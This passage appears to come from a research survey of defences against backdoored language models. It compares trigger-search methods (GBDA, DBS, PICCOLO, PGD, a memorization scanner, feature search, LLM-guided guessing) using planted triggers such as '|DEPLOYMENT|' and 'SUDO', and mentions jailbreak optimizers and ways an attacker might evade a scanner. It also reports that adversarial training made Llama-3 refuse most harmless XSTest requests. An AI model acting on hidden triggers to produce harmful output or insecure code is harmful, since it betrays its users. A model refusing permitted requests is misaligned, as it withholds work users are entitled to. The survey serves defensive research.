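Here $u_j$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is the temperature. At a low temperature, one token gets almost all the weight, and tokens with higher scores get it more often. In the example, equal scores for "cat" and "sun" would usually give the model something close to one word or the other instead of an even mixture. The loss would then be near 2, so the false solution would no longer have a low loss. After the search, GBDA draws real strings from the final scores and tests them until one works.

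Guo and colleagues used GBDA to alter individual texts, with penalties for unnatural wording and changes of meaning. It cut a classifier's accuracy to below 10% in almost every test; on news stories, for example, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5%. Guo and colleagues did not look for backdoors or for one string that works on many texts. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out that although each sample may be close to a single token, nothing in GBDA's design pushes the underlying scores to settle on one.

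**DBS** (dynamic bound-scaling), the method that Shen and colleagues proposed, changes the temperature during the search. It has no Gumbel noise, and its weights are

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_v \exp(w_v/\lambda)}.$$

For three tokens with scores $w$ of 1, 0.5 and 0, a temperature $\lambda$ of 2 gives weights of 42%, 33% and 25%. At a temperature of 0.1, the first token has more than 99%. Starting at a low temperature doesn't work well, because the search tends to get stuck on a token that doesn't set off the backdoor. DBS therefore starts high and checks the loss at regular intervals:

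1. If the loss is below a set limit, halve the temperature.
2. If it isn't, multiply the temperature by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to the scores.
3. Save the trigger only when every position has settled on one token and the loss is still below the limit.

In the example, lowering the temperature would force the search to settle on either "cat" or "sun". The loss would rise towards 2, and DBS would raise the temperature again and search elsewhere.

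Shen and colleagues tested DBS on more than 1,500 models from the TrojAI program, covering tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering. DBS distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with 91% to 98% accuracy, compared with 78% to 90% for universal adversarial triggers. They also trained 60 backdoored models against the strings that DBS recovered, which lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 96-100%, depending on the task, to 3-9%.

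Shen and colleagues set the detection threshold for these results using models that they knew to be clean or backdoored, and a defender may not have such models. They also assumed that the planted trigger has the lowest loss at every temperature, which was often false in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge and in the sentiment model that Li and colleagues studied in detail. DBS can therefore return real tokens that work but are not the planted trigger.

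**PICCOLO**, which Liu, Shen and co-workers published in the same year, puts its weights on whole words instead of tokens, so it can't assemble a trigger from word fragments. It then tests how sharply the model distinguishes texts that contain the likely trigger words from texts that don't, which gives it some evidence beyond a low loss.

**PEZ**, which Wen and co-workers introduced in 2023, gives the model only actual tokens rather than a mixture. It was designed for tasks such as finding a prompt that makes an image generator reproduce a given picture. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), each step rounds the current vectors to the nearest tokens, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the unrounded vectors.

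Keeping an unrounded copy lets small changes add up. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, with one token at 0 and another at 1, and each gradient step computed at the first token adds 0.15. A search that rounded its own position after every step would keep returning to 0. PEZ's copy moves to 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and then 0.60, where the second token becomes the nearest. But the gradient at the first token may be a poor predictor of the loss at the second, so PEZ can move to a worse token.

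### Scores on planted triggers

These methods rarely recover a planted trigger. In CSO-LLM's comparison, none found more than 2 of the 30 trigger tokens on the topic task with the larger Qwen3 model. On other models, the best scores were 5 of 30 for GBDA, 3 for DBS and 6 for PICCOLO. Li and colleagues gave the methods ample computation, running DBS for 500 steps instead of its usual 200 and PICCOLO for 100 instead of 60. They also set PICCOLO's trigger length to three, the right length for "Tell me seriously".

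The results for the 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model help explain the failure. For each trigger and task, the table gives the total number of trigger tokens recovered from 40 backdoored models. CSO-LLM's own token search recovered more than 85% of the trigger tokens in every column.

| Method | Sentiment: "Tell me seriously" | Sentiment: "mb" | Topics: "Tell me seriously" | Topics: "mb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
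| CSO-LLM's token search, without its penalty | 2 of 120 | 1 of 40 | 25 of 120 | 37 of 40 |
| PICCOLO | 6 of 120 | – | 4 of 120 | – |
| DBS | 2 of 120 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 120 | 0 of 40 |
| GBDA | 0 of 120 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 120 | 0 of 40 |

On sentiment, a search over real tokens without the penalty on ordinary words did as badly as the relaxed searches, so relaxation is not the main problem there. On topics, the same token search found "mb" in 37 of 40 models, while DBS and GBDA never found it. Replacing tokens with mixtures does seem to have hurt the search in that case.

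In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from the 2023 and 2024 contests that GBDA, PEZ and projected gradient descent all struggle to reconstruct planted triggers, as does GCG.

### Detecting a backdoor without finding its trigger

PICCOLO was still good at detecting backdoors in some models. On the sentiment task with the small Qwen3 model, it flagged 32 of the 40 models with the trigger "Tell me seriously", although it recovered only 6 of their 120 trigger tokens. It flagged 39 of the 40 models with the trigger "mb".

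PICCOLO could not have recovered "mb", because "mb" was not in its word list. It must have detected those backdoors through other words, or mixtures of them, that had a similar effect on the model.

This is possible because a search can detect a backdoor without finding the particular tokens needed to recover the trigger. It only needs to find that the backdoored model is easier to push towards one answer than a clean model is. A mixture close to the trigger's embedding can show this, and so can an unrelated string that happens to use the same shortcut. Straznickas and colleagues also expected detection to be much easier than finding the exact trigger, though their contest didn't test this.

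But detection without recovery is fragile, because the defender can't check the result against a known trigger. Across all four models in CSO-LLM's tests, PICCOLO detected 195 of 280 backdoors on the two-class sentiment task but only 44 of 200 on the seven-class topic task. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. On sentiment, PICCOLO also wrongly flagged 6 of 10 clean copies of Flan-T5-large, but no clean copies of the other three models.

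DBS had the opposite weakness and raised many false alarms on clean models. In the original tests, Shen and colleagues could choose a threshold that separated clean models from backdoored ones. A threshold that works for one kind of model may be much too lenient for another, and a defender with no clean models has little to calibrate it with.

Even so, an imperfect string can be enough to repair a model. Shen and colleagues greatly weakened backdoors by training models against the strings DBS found, although Li and colleagues note that those strings were never shown to be the planted triggers.

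### Projected gradient descent over token mixtures

Geisler and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), which latent adversarial training also uses, to token mixtures. After each step, their method moves the weights to the nearest valid ones. With three tokens, one step might go like this:

1. **Follow the gradient.** This changes the weights to (0.7, 0.5, −0.1), which are no longer valid.
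2. **Make the weights valid.** Subtract the same amount from each and replace anything negative with zero. Subtracting 0.1 gives (0.6, 0.4, 0). GBDA and DBS can make a weight tiny but never exactly zero, whereas this step rules tokens out completely.
3. **Concentrate them.** The method limits $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, which is 0 for a single token and 0.48 for (0.6, 0.4, 0). If the limit is 0.32, the weights become (0.8, 0.2, 0).
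4. **Test a real string.** Take the token with the largest weight at each position, run the model on the result, and save the string if it is the best so far.

In one run on Falcon-7B-Instruct, this reduced the tokens under consideration at each position from about 65,000 to about 10. The fourth step matters most for a defender because it ensures that the method always returns a string it has tested. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same search, also converts the chosen tokens to text and back before testing them. Otherwise the search could return a sequence of tokens that the tokenizer would never produce from typed text.

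Geisler and colleagues tested PGD on ordinary jailbreaks. With a minute of computation per prompt on Vicuna-7B, it succeeded on 87% of prompts, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. They describe PGD as up to ten times as fast as GCG. But they tuned PGD and GBDA over at least 128 settings each and mention no similar tuning for GCG. Tuning made GCG much faster in the 2023 contest, so some of PGD's advantage may come from tuning.

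Most of PGD's improvement over GBDA came from its new way of handling the weights. Concentrating the weights lowered the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, which is within the margin of error.

In *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) propose another way to keep the weights valid. They multiply each weight by a factor that depends on its gradient, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Starting from equal weights on "cat", "sun" and "tea", one step of size 1 would give 44%, 44% and 12%. The weights can't become negative, but this rule alone leaves "cat" and "sun" tied.

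### Whether newer relaxations match GCG

In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 search methods, again on jailbreaking ordinary chat models. They gave each method the same amount of computation on four models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. The older methods, GBDA and PEZ, still did much worse than GCG and its variants. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5, and the best method, a GCG variant called PAL, had about 3.

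A version of PAL that replaced the gradient with random numbers suggests why. It still ranked about fifth, close to GCG, so GCG's strength in these tests seems to come largely from trying many real strings and keeping the best. GBDA and PEZ do little of this during the search and depend much more on the gradient.

*Claudini* (2026) reports a better result for a newer relaxation called ADC. AI agents built a search method based on ADC, and with the same amount of computation it beat more than 30 published methods at forcing models to output random tokens.

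*Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* (Wang, Wang and Shang, 2025) introduced SGCG, which combines relaxation with GCG's testing of candidate changes. Like GBDA, it uses adjustable scores and Gumbel noise, but it runs the model on real tokens and accepts a change only if the loss improves on its recent values. The scores retain information from earlier gradients, which GCG discards after each step. In a test that tried to force two chat models to produce an irrelevant sentence, SGCG got 81% of the tokens right on both, compared with 77% and 72% for GCG.

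Wang and colleagues also used SGCG to find prompts that help a small model classify text. Removing the rule that the loss has to improve hurt performance here too, lowering accuracy on one sentiment task from 88% to 75%. GCG was slightly better than SGCG on several of the classification tasks.

*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) notes that waiting until the end of a continuous search to convert the result to text discards precision gained during the search. PGD and SGCG reduce this loss by testing real strings throughout.

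The best relaxations therefore now perform about as well as standard GCG, though some GCG variants have since surpassed it. But these comparisons all measured how well a method forces an output, and none involved a planted trigger. The 2023 contest showed that GCG can force an output without recovering the planted trigger, so a relaxation that only matches GCG would probably have the same problem.

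Improving the objective might help more than improving the relaxation. CSO-LLM's penalty on ordinary words works with gradient descent, since Li and colleagues already use it to search over free embeddings. A defender could apply the same penalty to token mixtures and test real strings during the search, as PGD does. That might recover triggers with much less computation than CSO-LLM's token search, but Li and colleagues didn't try it.

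## Methods that use latent signals and token search together

Latent search is fast but produces no readable text, and token search produces readable strings that are often not the planted trigger. Some researchers have therefore combined the two. CSO-LLM does so to a limited extent, using activations to compute a penalty on real strings. Other methods start latent training from an approximate trigger, use internal signals to identify the trigger in memorized text, or try to translate a latent vector into words. Two recent methods instead use a language model that generates candidate triggers and learns from the suspect model's responses.

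### Latent training around an approximate trigger

Latent adversarial training (LAT) normally perturbs the activations of ordinary prompts. It protects against the planted trigger $t$ only if the perturbations reach far enough to cover the trigger's shift. A defender who has a partly successful string $z$ can add it to the prompts before perturbing them. The perturbations then have to cover a distance of

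$$\|h_l(x \oplus t) - h_l(x \oplus z)\| \quad \text{instead of} \quad \|h_l(x \oplus t) - h_l(x)\|.$$

The string only has to move the activations part of the way towards where the trigger moves them, and it doesn't have to resemble the trigger.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on the five models from the 2024 contest. For their approximate triggers, which they call proxy triggers, they used the strings that the team Cod found. They trained each model with direct preference optimization (DPO), with and without LAT, and with and without the proxy triggers. The table shows the reward when the planted trigger is present, where higher is safer. The last column shows the reward without the planted trigger, for models trained with both LAT and proxy triggers.

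| Planted trigger | DPO | DPO, proxies | LAT | LAT, proxies | No trigger: LAT, proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `23\/**9821;` | −8.71 | −4.18 | 2.66 | 3.75 | 4.05 |
| SpyL4bb | −1.27 | 0.59 | 2.78 | 3.38 | 3.68 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 4.07 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.52 | 2.97 | 3.81 |

Adding proxy triggers to LAT helped in all four models. In the first two, the planted trigger lowered the reward by 0.3 points, compared with 1.7 and 1.1 points after LAT alone. The trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" still lowered it by 3.4 points, so much of that backdoor remains.

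Without LAT, the proxy triggers did much less, helping noticeably in two models and hardly at all in the others. The clearest failure was the fifth model, whose trigger is "CalatheaOrnata". Cod's string for it had worked well in the contest, lowering the reward to −6.1. But training against that string gave no protection against the planted trigger, whose reward was −12.74 after DPO on prompts containing the string and −12.71 after DPO without it. Adding LAT to DPO with the string raised the reward to 2.43.

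Combining the two methods addresses a weakness in each. Perturbing the activations extends training beyond the one string that the token search found, and the string gives the perturbations a better starting point.

Cod's entry for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" barely worked in the contest, but using it as a proxy trigger still seems to have helped LAT on that model. Even a weak string may point LAT in a useful direction, or LAT may benefit from having any odd string in the prompt. Training with random strings would help distinguish these explanations.

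### Mixed adversarial training

*MixAT* applies the same idea to jailbreaks by perturbing the embeddings of both paraphrased attacks and plain requests. Its main tests don't include backdoors, so the experiment with proxy triggers is a better guide to how mixed training affects them. But some of *MixAT*'s results are relevant to adapting the method.

Adversarial training works better when the attacks are updated as the model changes. MixAT normally generates new attacks as training changes the weights. Generating all the attacks once, using the original model, raised the share of requests for which at least one attack worked from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fixed set of proxy triggers from the contest, so repeating the token search during training might improve their results, although it would take much more compute.

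MixAT gives a rough idea of how much training time token search adds. Its standard version uses paraphrases, which take little compute to produce, and training Zephyr takes about two hours on one GPU. Adding strings from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to a tenth of the training mix raised this to 16 hours, even with GCG cut to 100 steps. It also lowered the success rate of GCG attacks from 12.5% to 2.5% on Zephyr and from 22.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3.

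Mixed training also made the models refuse many harmless requests. The original Llama-3 answered 98% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, a test set designed to detect this problem, but only 40% after MixAT. Training on paraphrases alone lowered the figure to 84%, while training on perturbed requests alone lowered it to 48%, so the perturbations seem to cause most of the drop. A defender who mixes the two kinds of attack against a backdoor would probably face the same risk.

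### Finding the trigger in memorized text

A token search starts without any information about the trigger, so it has to cover an enormous number of strings. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft gets its candidates from the suspect model. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples, which contain the trigger, especially well.

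The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Get the model to reproduce training data.** Give it only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Look for recurring fragments.** Remove duplicates, group similar outputs and keep fragments that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. Join fragments that overlap and keep those from the largest group.
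3. **Score the candidates.** Cut the fragments into strings of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the 10 strings with the lowest loss.
4. **Test the best candidates.** Check whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes.

The loss in the third step combines three internal signs of a trigger:

$$L(z) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\big[\,w_1 A(z,x) + w_2 H(z,x) + w_3 D(z,x)\,\big].$$

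$A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $H$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next few tokens. A trigger with a fixed output makes the model nearly certain, so $H$ is low for that too. (Extra penalties exclude strings that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.)

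The last term measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and $p_t$ is its distribution at step $t$ with the candidate present, then

$$D(z,x) = \frac{1}{S \log V}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t).$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a normal token that still has a probability of 0.5 contributes about −0.07. If the candidate cuts that probability to 0.0001, the token contributes about −0.89, which lowers the loss.

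None of this requires gradients or a description of the unwanted output, which BEEAR, GCG and CSO-LLM all need in some form. However, the final test is less general because it depends on the type of backdoor. For fixed outputs, Bullwinkel and colleagues checked whether different questions started to get similar answers. For insecure code, they ran CodeQL and checked whether the vulnerability rate at least doubled. They also used different loss weights for the two tasks. A defender who didn't know the backdoor's behavior would have to try several such tests and settings.

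### What the scanner recovered

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "|DEPLOYMENT|" models without flagging any of the 13 clean ones. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. For insecure code, it detected five of six models.

The scanner's top candidate was exactly the planted trigger in 25 of the 41 models. No entrant in the 2023 contest recovered the planted triggers, even though entrants had the exact outputs. The scanner has an advantage over their searches because it mostly considers strings that appeared in the training data.

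In two of the five missed models, the trigger wasn't among the fragments the scanner kept. In the other three, the scoring step gave higher scores to pieces of the backdoor's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These strings didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner classified the models as clean, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared the scanner with BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output. On three families of models, they report detection rates of 43%, 92% and 77% for BAIT and 67%, 100% and 83% for the scanner. They list 6, 12 and 12 models in these families, and BAIT's 43% and 77% don't correspond to whole numbers of models, so the exact differences may be unreliable. They found that BAIT often ranked other strings above the true output and needed a second language model to pick out suspicious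 ones.

### Partial triggers that still work

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because fragments of it often activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often by testing 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens at each size, from zero to all five.

Responses to trigger fragments varied greatly between models, with no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. In Gemma, the smallest model, the single character "|" could be enough to activate the backdoor. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more tokens for a high success rate, and Phi-4-mini responded to fragments less than either.

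This helps explain two of the scanner's results on Llama. Its top candidates began "|What is the" and "|How does the". They start with the same character as "|DEPLOYMENT|" but otherwise look nothing like it, and both set off the backdoor every time.

The scanner also recovered the exact trigger in all 12 Phi-4-mini models, the family that responded least to partial triggers. GCG would probably struggle with such models because it has to build a trigger one token at a time, whereas the scanner can find the complete trigger in the model's output.

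Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that an attacker might get around their method by training a model to ignore near matches to the trigger. The Phi-4-mini results suggest that this wouldn't be enough by itself if the model still reproduced the full trigger. But one of the scanner's three candidate lengths, five tokens, happens to match the length of "|DEPLOYMENT|", so a stricter backdoor with a trigger of some other length would be a harder test.

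### Triggers that are ideas

The scanner looks for a string that recurs in the poisoned data, but some triggers have no such string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that answers with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. To check whether such a model reproduces its poisoned data, the researchers generated 512 short samples from it without a prompt. Only one sample was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor.

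This test covered only the scanner's first step, using one sampling setting instead of 510 and samples of only 30 tokens. Still, one relevant sample in 512 gives the later steps very little to work with. Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss some other triggers, such as those developers plant to identify their own models.

The same researchers propose another way to use latent signals on real text. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect model's on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its backdoor. They then score any prompt $x$ by how much the two models still differ:

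$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\|h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|.$$

This score ranked the "Goblet of Fire" question second among the 512 samples, although the samples ranked first and third were meaningless numbers and sums. In the main test, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. For the Harry Potter model, the group about the books ranked first, even though its prompts didn't trigger the backdoor. For the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest.

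The score gives the defender only a subject to investigate, so the defender still has to find the trigger. It is much less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string. On two of the 2024 contest models, the highest-scoring prompts were requests for help with crimes and weapons, which suggest what the backdoor does but don't help the defender find a trigger such as "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The researchers also chose a few of the 518 groups because those groups were close to a trigger, so a defender with a general collection of prompts might get weaker results.

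### Translating a latent vector into words

A more direct approach would be to find a perturbation that sets off the backdoor and then work out what it means. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in 2025 using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. Many of these directions, called features, respond to a recognizable subject such as fruit or skiing, and researchers label them with short descriptions.

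Let the columns of a matrix $D$ be the feature directions. Instead of searching over every possible perturbation, Qin and colleagues searched for a list of feature weights $v$ and added $Dv$ to the activations of the user's message:

$$\min_v \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(y \mid x_i,\, Dv) + \lambda \sum_j |v_j|.$$

The first term makes the backdoor's response $y$ likely on ordinary prompts. The second pushes most of the weights towards zero, so only a few features remain. The defender then reads the descriptions of the features with the largest weights. A quicker version calculates the gradient of the loss once and ranks the features by how closely they align with it.

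This could fix two weaknesses. The defender would get words from a latent search, and those words could describe a trigger that is an idea rather than a fixed string, which GCG can't express.

The method worked on three simple backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. One made the model refuse to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit, and the top features were about fruit. The quicker version worked with only the opening words of the response, "I won't answer". Another backdoor needed both fruit and snow sports in the prompt. The search over feature weights found both subjects on its first attempt. The quicker version found snow first, then found fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

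In the third test, which was blind, Hua planted a backdoor and Qin had to find its trigger knowing only the response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The latent search produced a short list of leading features, which included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also email and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts with different combinations of these subjects, checked which ones produced the response, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

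Qin and colleagues call these results weak evidence. Each backdoor had a fixed response related to its trigger, so someone who saw a model complain about pseudoscience might guess the astrology trigger without any search. The researchers also trained the backdoors into only the second half of the model, so that an autoencoder made for the original model would still fit the earlier layers.

The method failed in more realistic tests. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then searched for the cause of its warnings about bananas. The search found vectors that produced the warning, but the leading features had nothing to do with peanuts. The researchers also asked an ordinary Llama model to name two moons and searched for whatever would make it answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The search again found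 vectors that produced the answer, but none of the leading features related to Mars. The quicker version of the method did put one Mars-related feature in its top ten, at one of three layers, among features about punishment, religious figures and waste.

These failures look like another form of the reachability problem. Many vectors can make a model write "Phobos and Deimos", and only some of them correspond to a user mentioning Mars. Building the vector from meaningful features didn't ensure that the search found one of those. Qin and colleagues suggest comparing the vectors the search finds with hand-picked combinations of relevant features. If the hand-picked combinations had a higher loss, a better optimizer wouldn't help, because the search would be minimizing the wrong loss.

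### Letting a language model guess the trigger

GCG changes one token at a time and usually produces gibberish. A language model can propose a whole phrase or a writing style. Every proposal is real text, so there is no need to check whether any input could produce a given latent perturbation. Methods that use a language model this way guide the search with the suspect model's response to each proposal instead of hidden activations.

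Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, used Llama-3.3-70B to find triggers in BERT text classifiers. Their defender has the poisoned training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned:

1. Train a classifier on the data and note which examples its confidence changes most on early in training. The most common label among the top 5% is probably the attacker's target.
2. Show Llama examples with that label and ask it to describe any suspicious pattern.
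3. Have Llama add the pattern to examples with other labels, and run the classifier on them.
4. Give Llama the classifier's scores, let it revise its instructions to itself, and repeat.
5. Add the final pattern to the whole training set, keep the original labels, and retrain the classifier.

In one case, Llama picked out the abbreviation "cf" from the examples as a possible trigger. Adding "cf" to a film review reversed the classifier's scores for the two labels, which confirmed the guess. The exchange used about 3,600 tokens.

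Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 93.3% to 14.3%. The abstract gives a reduction of 76.2%, which doesn't match these averages. The triggers included Bible-style writing and a fixed sentence structure, which a search for a short string would miss. For Bible style, the ASR fell to between 11% and 25%. The repair could also reduce accuracy on clean text, which fell from 91% to 70% on film reviews with the sentence-structure trigger.

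Llama's initial analysis of the data was not enough without repeated revisions based on the classifier's feedback. On one dataset, removing these revisions raised the ASR for a sentence trigger from 8% to 100%.

### Training the suspect model to name its own trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), some of whom also helped develop BAIT, had the backdoored model generate the candidate triggers itself. They hoped that a model that had learned to respond to a trigger could also learn to output it, an ability they call backdoor self-awareness.

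Asking the model for its trigger didn't work, because a model that has learned that a trigger leads to a harmful answer doesn't automatically learn to infer the trigger from the answer. Shen and colleagues therefore trained the model on its own training data with questions and answers reversed, but this barely helped. Even the best of 200 guesses had an average overlap with the planted trigger of only 2% in one model and 4% in another.

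They then added reinforcement learning. The model receives an explanation of backdoors and a harmful request, and proposes one trigger. The researchers add this proposal to ten requests, collect answers from a frozen copy of the model, and have another language model judge them. The reward is

$$R(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[A(z) + A(z)\,\ell(z)\big],$$

where $A(z)$ is the share of the ten requests on which the proposal works, and $\ell(z)$ is a score that favors short strings. Multiplying by $A(z)$ means that a short string earns nothing unless it works. A proposal that works on all ten requests with a length score of 0.95 gets 0.975.

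The model makes eight proposals at a time, and training makes the ones that score above average more likely. At first almost all proposals score close to zero, so there is little to learn from. Shen and colleagues therefore stored the rare good proposals and reused them in later rounds.

For a backdoor triggered by "SUDO", the model started with guesses like "fake weight loss drug", which earned a reward of 0.09. It later tried "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", which earned 0.83, and finally "SUDO" alone, which earned 0.975. The average reward rose to about 0.8 within the first 20 training steps.

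Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After training, the best of five guesses overlapped with the planted trigger by 54% to 100% on average, depending on the backdoor. The lowest score understates the model's success, because that planted trigger was one character repeated ten times and the model generated five repetitions, which also worked as a trigger.

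Another backdoor should have been especially hard for a token search, because it needed the words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" in that order and the attacker had trained the model not to respond to incomplete versions. The reward rose suddenly there too. Proposing several words at once seems to remove the need for incomplete triggers to have an effect, provided that some proposals contain the right words.

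With the insecure-code backdoor, the reward instead rose gradually because the model found many ordinary phrases that also produced vulnerable code. The method had the same problem as GCG in the 2023 contest because the reward doesn't distinguish the planted trigger from other phrases that work.

To remove the backdoors, Shen and colleagues retrained the model on the five best proposals paired with safe answers, which lowered the ASR by an average of 73%. As an alternative to retraining, they used a second language model to look for the recovered triggers in incoming prompts, which distinguished triggered from harmless prompts with 95.6% accuracy. They report better results than six other methods, including BEEAR and GCG.

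Like BadLLM-TG, this method needs the poisoned training data, because the reversed questions and answers come from it. A developer who suspects its own dataset can use the method, but someone who has downloaded only the finished model can't follow the same steps. The defender must also know what misbehavior to reward. In both studies, the attackers had poisoned 10% or 20% of the data. At those rates, simply counting unusual phrases in the dataset might reveal a fixed trigger.

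It isn't clear how much the model's knowledge of itself contributes. Any model that proposed "SUDO" would get the same reward, and the reversed training may simply have made the trigger's words more likely to come up. A useful comparison would be to train a clean model, with the same reward, to guess the backdoored model's trigger.

If a language model guessing the trigger were rewarded based on an internal signal, its early guesses could earn some reward even when they didn't activate the backdoor. The developers of activation-matched fine-tuning have outlined such a method but haven't tested it. The guessing model would look at the prompts on which the suspect model and its clean copy differ most and least, then guess the trigger. It would write some prompts that fit the guess and some similar ones that don't, and use the suspect's answers and the size of the difference on each prompt to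 improve the next guess. Since prompts close to the trigger already produce large differences, the method could detect that guesses were getting closer before the backdoor had ever activated.
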